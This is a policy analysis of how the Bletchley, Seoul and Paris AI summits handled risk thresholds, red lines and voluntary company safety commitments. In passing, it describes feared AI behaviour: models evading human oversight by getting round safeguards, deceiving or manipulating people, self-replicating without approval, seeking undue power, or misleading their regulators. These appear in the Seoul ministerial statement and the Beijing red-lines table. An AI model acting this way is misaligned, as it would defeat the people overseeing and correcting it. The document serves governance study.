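# How the AI summits from Bletchley to Paris handled risk thresholds and red lines

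## What thresholds and red lines are, and what Bletchley agreed in 2023

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in Seoul in May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo. All the declarations and commitments that governments and companies have made at these meetings are voluntary, and none is a treaty.

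A recurring question about thresholds and red lines is whether governments and companies should set them before the dangerous capability exists. Such a limit would be the level of risk or model capability at which developers must add safeguards, change course or stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, argues for setting limits early because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and a limit set in advance leaves less room for that reasoning. The paper concedes that companies may instead be tempted to understate the risk to stay within the limit. Another difficulty is that nobody knows exactly where the limit belongs, and one in the wrong place will either block harmless work or let something dangerous through.

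### Four kinds of limit

The summits deal mainly with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an expert survey run with the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, provides useful definitions of limits on such models. It defines a threshold as a point fixed in advance above which additional mitigations (measures that lower a risk) become necessary. A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is something the model can do, paired with adequate safeguards for it. A risk threshold is a probability of harm together with its severity. A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations. In wider debate, the term also covers uses of AI.

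Usage of these terms is not settled. Schuett and colleagues note that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean the capability alone and treat the safeguards as the response to crossing it. OpenAI once called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". "Red line" has no universally accepted definition, and the press often uses it for any of the four.

Suppose a company has trained a model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and has added safeguards that block most requests for that help. A capability threshold would let the company release the model if the safeguards met the threshold's requirements. A red line at that capability would prohibit release, however good the safeguards were. A training compute threshold depends only on how many operations went into training. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10^25 operations, and the US executive order of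 October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26. Koessler and colleagues would use such figures only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, because computation is easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk.

A risk threshold needs a number, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people, which comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year. Applying that limit to the invented model requires an estimate of how many people will try to misuse it and how far they will get. If 100 people try each year, the safeguards stop 90, and each of the other ten has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an event, the yearly risk is about 1 in 100. That is 100 times the limit, so the company must withhold the model or improve its safeguards. But the 1 in 1,000 chance is a guess, because nobody has measured it, and a guess of 1 in 100,000 would put the same model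 exactly at the limit.

The limit itself is no easier to agree on. When the UK's Health and Safety Commission set limits for the transport of dangerous substances, it treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people as unacceptable. The Swiss environment office set its limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion. The two limits, which Koessler and colleagues take from a survey of safety regulators, differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of deaths. How much risk a society should bear, and for what benefit, is partly a question of values, so better data would not close that gap.

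Civil aviation has a working risk threshold. The US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" is one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate this risk because aircraft fly an enormous number of hours, part failures are recorded, and one flight-hour is much like another. AI developers have little data from past incidents, so Koessler and colleagues expect risk estimates to lean on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. The harms people fear most are rare and very large, and researchers poorly understand why models fail. Relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A general-purpose model also has no natural equivalent of the flight-hour, because an hour of use could involve anything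 from finding a recipe to attempting an attack on a power grid.

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records a later expert panel at which participants raised much the same objections to borrowing figures from aviation and nuclear power. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants complete data before naming a figure, but it is less useful to a regulator who has to enforce one next year. As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating risk thresholds now, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

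### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments at the first summit chose none of the four. On 1 November 2023 they agreed on a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed it, as did the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, emphasised that China had signed. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) recalled that some people had said China should not be invited and others that no agreement with it was possible. He thought both were wrong.

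In the Declaration, the signatories warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They said this harm could come from intentional misuse or from a loss of control over systems that do not do what people intend. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. They said these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what frontier models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They considered it especially urgent to understand the risks better because AI was changing at a rapid and uncertain rate and investment in it was accelerating.

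The signatories agreed on a two-part agenda. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and "respective risk-based policies" with more transparency from companies, better evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. "Respective" means that each government keeps its own policy, and the signatories accepted that these policies might differ with national circumstances and law.

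The governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Only the commitment to act is conditional, and the declaration does not specify who decides when action is appropriate. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times in the short document. The closest it comes to a limit is a remark that countries could make "classifications and categorisations of risk" where appropriate and according to national circumstances. Such a scheme could include a threshold, but no country is required to have a scheme. The declaration assigns developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and mitigate harmful capabilities. It sets no capability, probability or amount of computation at which anyone must act, prohibits no capability, and does not contain the word "pause".

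In the same paragraph as their promise to act, the countries at Bletchley also agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that maximises the benefits of AI while taking the risks into account. So the first summit text already reflected the concern that safety rules might hold back innovation too much.

Kinnard (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals, so it would be a little unfair to fault the Declaration for not setting limits. The hosts wanted a first international statement about the nature of the risks, and they got one. The range of signatories probably helps explain why the Declaration commits them to so little, since a threshold precise enough to stop a project would have had to suit both Washington and Beijing. China did not attend the second day,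 when a smaller group of countries "with shared values" met.

### Thresholds in the summit's other papers

Thresholds did come up at Bletchley, in papers that no government signed. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a collection of 42 suggested practices published five days before the summit, treats them most fully. Its first chapter covers "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance how it will manage risk as its models grow more capable. The company assesses a model's risks before developing or deploying it, sets "risk thresholds", and commits to specific mitigations at each one. It then assesses the risk that would remain after those mitigations. If a model reaches a threshold before the promised mitigations are in place, the company should be ready to pause training or restrict access.

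Each threshold should include observations specific enough that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. Companies should also set lower, more cautious thresholds as a buffer, so that they do not overshoot the serious ones. They should tell the relevant government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment. The term "risk threshold" is used loosely, though. The example given is a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud, and a company may estimate probabilities but does not have to. By the definitions above, that is closer to a capability threshold.

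The government called the paper a "potential menu" for a handful of companies and told readers not to take it as policy that anyone must enact. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release of the same day, described the central idea more bluntly, explaining that firms would set out ahead of time at what level of dangerous capability they would slow or pause their work. In October 2023, ministers were thus asking companies to write their own limits in advance.

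Few companies had done so. The UK government's companion page to *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists seven that had sent in safety policies at the government's request: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A group of 15 researchers compared six of these policies (all but Inflection's) with the 42 practices, giving up to two points for each practice. Anthropic came top with 82 per cent and Meta last with 48 per cent (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*). Only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling. Google DeepMind was still preparing its own, and Microsoft pointed to the one that OpenAI was drafting. The scores measure how well each company's document matched the government's list, not whether a threshold was in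 the right place or whether a company would respect it.

OpenAI already had one limit of sorts. OpenAI (2023) told the summit that a Deployment Safety Board it shared with Microsoft had to approve the release of any model above "a certain capability threshold". GPT-4 was the first model above this threshold. But the board had no say over whether to train a model, and OpenAI's update did not specify the threshold.

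The sharpest criticism came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he judged none of the policies close to adequate. He thought it good that companies had begun to note conditions under which they would pause, but objected that they would keep scaling up unless some vaguely worded condition was met. He wanted them not to scale up unless they could show a need to. He also wanted governments to set compute and capability thresholds themselves, and he raised a problem that the official papers pass over. If a leading company reaches its threshold and stops, and small research groups are not far behind, somebody needs a plan for those groups. Any limit that binds only the company that wrote it has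 this gap, even if one doesn't share Soares's view of the danger or his wish for an indefinite halt.

Summit participants also discussed "defining risk thresholds" at a session on what developers should do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), its record of the first day's roundtables, reports the conclusion that better company policies had to be in place in "months, not years". It describes these policies as only a baseline, not a replacement for government standards and regulation. Participants in another roundtable, on loss of control, raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier development, but cautioned that a pause would work only if governments could keep bad actors from getting round it.

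The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records the idea that came closest to a government threshold. Some participants suggested that above certain capability thresholds, governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, which would create "gates" before deployment. Others proposed official standards for how often an AI system may fail or surprise its users, or expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. The chair listed all of these ideas as "more ambitious policies" for later summits to take up. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies did agree to test new models before release, but the summary does not specify a test result that would keep a model off the market.

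This order of business matched Sunak's own view. A week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He had moved a little by the closing press conference, where he said that binding requirements "will likely be necessary" but should rest on evidence from the testing that his new AI Safety Institute would carry out, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). The Labour opposition wanted to go faster, and promised that same evening to make firms report before they trained models over a certain capability threshold, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023).

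Sunak's approach of testing first and legislating later is reasonable for rules that depend on what the tests find. But there is still an argument for fixing limits early, because anyone who chooses a limit after seeing the results already knows which models it would stop.

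## Seoul 2024: governments promise to identify thresholds and companies promise to set them

South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was smaller than Bletchley but went further on thresholds. On the first day, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for their own models and, in the extreme, not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union announced a plan to identify thresholds too.

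In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", supported cooperation between national AI safety institutes and took note of the companies' commitments, but did not mention thresholds. The declaration and the ministers' statement are both in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an assessment by two researchers at the Washington think tank, finds some merit in the complaint that adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda diluted what had made Bletchley unique.

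### The ministers' plan

In paragraph 1.2 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the ministers acknowledged a role "in identifying thresholds" at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They would share this role with companies, civil society, academics and the international community. The Bletchley Declaration had not mentioned thresholds. The ministers acknowledged this role without committing to any specific action.

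The same paragraph lists criteria that a risk assessment "may include": what a model can do and tends to do, its limitations, its safeguards and how well they resist attack, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the wider system around it, and its reach. The list is sensible, but it includes safeguards, while the ministers' thresholds concern risk without mitigations. A model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen would therefore cross the threshold however good its safeguards were. Such a threshold shows when safeguards become necessary, but not whether the existing ones are good enough, which is harder to judge.

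Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 contain the two named examples of severe risk. The first is a model's ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. The ministers pointed to existing law, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, for governments' own conduct. The second is a model's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, including by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without explicit human approval. "Propensity" extends the example to what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Cyberattacks are not among the examples, although the Bletchley signatories had been especially worried about cybersecurity.

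Both examples describe a kind of danger without specifying an amount. A usable capability threshold for weapons would have to define "meaningfully" in measurable terms, such as how much more often novices complete the difficult steps with the model than without it. The ministers said only that assessing risk "may involve" defining and measuring such capabilities. On evasion of oversight, they first wanted more data about highly autonomous systems.

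The ministers came closest to a commitment in paragraph W3, near the end, where they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the French summit. That deadline, less than nine months away, is the firmest part of the paragraph. "Plan" states only an intention, and "identify" suggests that a threshold already exists, when somebody has to choose it. "Define" is the most useful verb, because developers and governments could test models against a definition. But even complete success would have produced only proposals for consideration. The ministers did not promise to adopt a threshold, did not name anyone to draft one, and did not set any consequence for a developer who crossed it.

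The British hosts described this more strongly. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release of the same day, countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had not called the thresholds shared, and they had not asked for risk thresholds in the strict sense, which would need a probability of harm. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, went further, reporting that the countries would develop "an internationally recognised threshold". The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* report on the second day described them as setting "red lines". The British reading is not unreasonable, since governments that plan to identify thresholds together presumably hope to end up with the same ones, but the signatories could keep their commitment without doing so.

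France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the hosts of the next four summits, all signed.

### The companies' promise

The companies' text is longer and more exact. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) along with Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, bringing the total to 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it handles severe risks, by the French summit.

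The first five of the eight paragraphs cover what such a framework must contain. Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under paragraph II, it sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and monitors how close each model comes to them. It should take advice on these thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, and explain how it chose the thresholds. It should also give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, which would let an outsider tell roughly how much risk the company considers intolerable.

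Paragraph III covers the mitigations that will keep risks within the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behaviour or better security for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Under Paragraph IV, if a model reaches a threshold, companies may continue developing and deploying it "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no mitigation can achieve that, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In Paragraph V, they promise to keep investing in all of this work.

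The remaining paragraphs are about accountability. Companies must assign people and resources to the work (VI), be publicly transparent about it (VII), and explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging their risks and their compliance (VIII). A company that involved no outsiders could comply with paragraph VIII by saying so.

Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said in the UK government's release that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on thresholds at which risks become severe. Even if the governments had finished their part, they would have defined only when a risk becomes severe, and companies would still have decided when a model was too risky to release.

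*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls paragraph IV a "strong pre-commitment" that puts the prevention of emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. The paragraph's wording is strong because it covers development as well as deployment and makes no exception for cases where a competitor is about to catch up. However, the clauses around it weaken the commitment.

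If a company sets its threshold at meaningful help to novices with biological weapons and its next model exceeds it, the company adds safeguards and then judges for itself whether the residual risk is low enough. If it has doubts, it can also move the threshold, because the signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve" with the science as long as they explain the changes publicly. Either way, the company has kept its promise. Allowing revisions is reasonable because the first thresholds anyone writes will probably be in the wrong place, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining them. But the same provision also lets a company relax an inconvenient limit, and only the published explanation would help an outsider distinguish that from correcting a mistake.

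The company commitments also have smaller gaps. Companies promised not to develop a dangerous model, which depends on spotting the danger before or during training, but they agreed to assess risks at those stages only "as appropriate". The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind its rivals could argue that its models fall outside them. Companies may withhold information from the public if they judge that its commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society. The British government's October 2023 list of suggested practices included telling the government whenever a model reached a threshold, but in Seoul companies agreed only to share details with governments "as appropriate".

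The companies may also base their thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or any combination of these. The only formal requirement is that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The sixteen companies could therefore set thresholds that nobody can compare. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked for "interoperable" thresholds in a comment for the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

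### Red lines, in the press and in Beijing

Neither promise contains a red line in the strict sense, because both allow a company to build a model with any capability if its safeguards are good enough. The ministers wrote of risks that would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and the companies of risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Where no adequate safeguard exists, a threshold works like a red line until one is developed.

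Reporters soon dropped this condition. In the UK government's release, Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, welcomed agreement on "red lines" where development would become unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Computer Weekly quoted her without those three words. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) has an even less accurate title, since the companies had agreed on a future decision, not on a device for switching a model off.

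Two months earlier, a group of scientists had proposed something much closer to real red lines. Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The 24 signatories of the resulting statement included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They also included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, according to *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, three of which resemble the ministers' examples.

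| Red line proposed in Beijing | Nearest example in the ministers' statement |
|---|---|
| No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Replication and adaptation without explicit human approval, as a way of evading oversight |
| No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly | None |
| No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons |
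| No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | None |
| No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it will cross the other lines | Manipulation and deception, as a way of evading oversight |

The scientists' list is wider. On weapons, it covers help to states as well as to terrorists, and it includes nuclear weapons. It is also more absolute, because the wording "no system should" makes no exception for a dangerous capability with good safeguards. In practice the difference is smaller, because a regulator would need a threshold for each of words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" before applying them, and the line on replication allows it with human permission.

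The Beijing scientists and the Seoul companies differed more sharply over proof. The scientists wanted developers to demonstrate that a system would not cross the red lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. They also wanted governments to register models above certain compute or capability thresholds, and to close global markets to developers from countries whose rules failed an international audit. Some participants at Bletchley had suggested a similar reversal of the burden of proof. The Seoul companies did not accept that burden, and would instead assess their own models and publish how they did it.

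None of the accounts of either meeting connects the ministers' examples to the Beijing list, although Concordia AI counts British government officials among the list's signatories. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, did raise the red lines in Seoul. He told the ministers' session that countries urgently needed to agree on "risks that may be intolerable to the international community" and cited the Beijing statement as a model, according to Concordia AI's transcript. But The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024) reported that the agreements were largely complete before delegates arrived, so he probably spoke too late to affect the wording.

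### China's position

China took part in the ministers' session but did not join the statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments present but not among those that adopted the text. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the same that day. China was also absent from the Seoul Declaration, but according to CSIS, the Declaration came from the leaders' session the evening before, and the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' session.

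None of these accounts explains why China stayed out of the ministers' statement. The UK government said only that China had engaged in the discussions on safety and that it looked forward to more. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) adds that China did not rule out taking part later. One possible reason is that Chinese diplomats prefer to work through the United Nations. Concordia AI had suggested this in the spring, when a Chinese vice-minister gave a speech on AI governance that seems not to have mentioned the Bletchley Declaration, but a comment on that speech can't settle what happened in Seoul. A general dislike of limits is not an obvious explanation either, because senior Chinese officials had been enthusiastic about the scientists' red lines in March, according to the organisers' own account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

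Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, although Tencent also attended the ministers' session. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had also signed the Beijing statement. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) takes the Chinese government's absence as a sign of limits to the consensus reached at Bletchley, and Zhipu's signature as a sign that Chinese companies were still engaged, though one signature is weak evidence of that. By signing, Zhipu accepted the same wording on intolerable risk as OpenAI and Google, which no Chinese official had done.

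### Arguments over voluntary pledges

The organisers saw that breadth as the main achievement. Rishi Sunak said that never before had so many leading companies from so many parts of the world agreed to the same safety commitments, and that this set a precedent for global standards. British officials also argued that a less strict approach had brought in companies from countries reluctant to bind their national champions, according to The Guardian's *First Companies Sign Up to AI Safety Standards* (2024). Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

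Going by the precedents listed in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, only three of the 16 signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already adopted the kind of framework the commitments called for. The others now had a set date for publishing one. The Guardian's reporter called the agreements toothless but still thought the summit had been worth holding, because its deadline and stage gave everyone a motive to sign.

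Several supporters wanted laws to follow. Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the pledge. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, praised the commitments in the official press release as a foundation for domestic regulation. Nine days later, *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* (Katzke, Simonelli and Hendrycks, 2024), a newsletter he co-wrote, opened with the Seoul agreement.

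Critics doubted that the laws would come, or that they would be any good if companies had written the first draft. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to companies deciding for themselves what is dangerous and told The Guardian that "now you need some teeth to it". Her colleague Matt Davies made the argument most fully in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*. He said governments did not wait for a complete body of evidence when they began to regulate medicines. They set a high bar for entering the market and gave regulators the power to decide whether a company's evidence met it. Detailed standards came later. Davies said companies have all the leverage in a voluntary system because "they can simply decide to walk away".

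Davies's example is a good answer to Sunak's question of how anyone could legislate for something nobody fully understands, since a medicines regulator can demand evidence without knowing in advance which drugs are harmful. The comparison is imperfect, because a general-purpose model, unlike a drug, has no stated use that a trial can test. Not everyone in the review agreed with Davies. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop was unimpressed by the pledges and pointed out that OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term risks. But he trusted politicians even less than companies to regulate a technology they did not understand, and he wanted it to develop further before governments stepped in.

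Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico found in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to provide that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* report on the first day. The magazine asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Those agreements have no penalty for a company that breaks them. The company would mainly risk its reputation, and only if outsiders could see enough of its testing to notice.

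## Paris 2025: the deadline for thresholds and the turn to innovation and inclusion

The ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Most of the visible follow-up came from the OECD, which asked experts and the public for their views on thresholds. No government appears to have proposed one, and the statement that 58 countries signed in Paris does not mention thresholds.

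### The OECD survey

The OECD opened a public consultation in July 2024. Its invitation, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, stated that 27 countries had "committed to setting risk thresholds", which overstates what the ministers had promised. Forty-five people and organisations replied by the 1 October deadline.

Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts alongside it from mid-September to mid-October. They invited 379 people, 166 of whom took part, and asked them to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The scores below are averages, so a score near zero can mean that the experts were indifferent or that they were divided.

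| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Some thresholds should be red lines | 1.01 |
| Companies that cross a red line should pause development and deployment | 1.27 |
| Companies that exceed a capability threshold and cannot mitigate the risk adequately should pause | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
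| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The last statement scored lowest of all 98, although it is close to what the companies promised in Seoul. The ministers' plan was much nearer to what the experts wanted.

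The score of 1.01 for having red lines at all is more informative than the support for pausing at one, because anyone who accepts that a capability is a red line has nearly accepted the pause already. Pausing at a capability threshold was one of the questions that divided the experts most, and 21.7 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. They averaged zero on whether risk estimates are too unreliable for a risk threshold to block deployment automatically.

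Training compute thresholds caused the widest disagreement. Private sector respondents tended to oppose using them to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others tended to favour it (0.79). Private sector respondents were also less keen on having to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). The experts did agree that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56, the highest score in the survey) and that conflicts of interest can distort the choice of thresholds (1.54).

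Some participants doubted that thresholds were the right tool. Schuett and colleagues admit that they did not ask about this directly, so they could not measure how many shared the doubt, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. They also acknowledge that the sample was small, with only 116 people finishing the survey, that respondents may have understood the key terms differently, and that every question was optional. They call the results suggestive rather than authoritative.

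An OECD expert group raised the same doubt when it discussed the preliminary results on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD (2025), participants thought a threshold made sense where risk rises steeply above a certain value, as it does with driving speed, but perhaps not elsewhere. The group also considered a 2025 project to identify technically and politically feasible red lines in high-risk industries. One expert called the project timely but warned that bans could block useful applications. The group settled on writing scenarios of AI's future instead.

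The full survey results came out in August 2025, six months after the ministers' deadline. Even if they had come out in time, they would have been little help in drafting thresholds, because the experts had rated general principles and had not been asked to choose a level of risk or capability.

### The Paris panel and the outside proposals

The OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session on thresholds on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, on a university campus outside Paris. The session's programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (OECD, 2025), lists it as an official side event and refers to the Seoul ministers' plan. Speakers included people from the EU's AI Office, the British institute, Google DeepMind, Meta, and the nuclear and aviation fields.

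According to the OECD's account of the session, participants noticed that developers had converged on similar dangers, usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Some warned that this agreement could be groupthink. Participants also found it hard to translate a risk threshold into a capability threshold, because developers model how a capability leads to harm in different ways. Others pointed out that stating a limit as a probability can hide the value judgement behind it.

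The organisers closed with a list of open questions much like those the ministers had started with in Seoul nine months earlier. They asked how to measure each type of threshold without developers gaming the measurement, how to build consensus, and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

Outside researchers were more willing to make proposals. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, urged governments to agree on interim thresholds in Paris and revise them at later summits. CFG's *AI risk thresholds* suggests combining an upper limit on training compute with three warning signs: a model's ability to help with biological synthesis, to replicate itself, and to alter and improve its own code. The paper mentions the EU and US compute figures as precedents but does not choose one. Its best argument is that regulators in radiology and food safety have set interim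 limits by expert consensus where data were scarce, and that an imperfect threshold protects the public better than none.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar case for "good, not perfect" thresholds. They recommend comparing what people can do with a model to a suitable base case, such as what they could do without it, and leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty. On that logic, a developer whose risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten might set its limit ten times lower. They cover eight kinds of risk, including weapons, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, because they think a narrow focus on catastrophic misuse neglects harms that AI already causes. They offer a template for setting thresholds and deliberately draw no red lines.

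So governments had usable starting points but no final numbers. Some were also working on limits at home. Raman and colleagues describe a US memorandum of October 2024 that told federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" in AI applications. They also cite a December draft of the EU's code of practice, under which developers would state the conditions that would stop them from going ahead with a model. Neither was a proposal to the other Seoul signatories. A working group on AI governance with 29 states met for seven months before the summit, but its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describe its task in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* as mapping the fields and needs of AI governance, with safety frameworks as one item.

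### The Paris statement

The signatories of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet affirmed six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- keeping it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for workers and growth;
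- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

To carry these out, nine countries launched a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories backed observatories on AI's energy use and effects on jobs.

The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has one three-sentence paragraph on trust and safety. In the first sentence, the signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety. In the second, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In the third, they promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and working on transparency.

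To "note" a commitment in a diplomatic text is to acknowledge it without endorsing it or promising to follow it up. The only risk the signatories named was information integrity. They did not mention severe risks, biological weapons, loss of control, frontier models or thresholds. They neither extended the deadline for the Seoul ministers' plan nor passed the work to a later summit.

These omissions were already in a draft dated 30 January, reproduced in *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The draft's paragraph on trust and safety is identical to the final one, and Transformer pointed out before the summit that thresholds were missing. A copy that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February differs from the final text in one sentence on governance and a few details. All the EU's member governments had endorsed the statement the evening before, according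 to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025).

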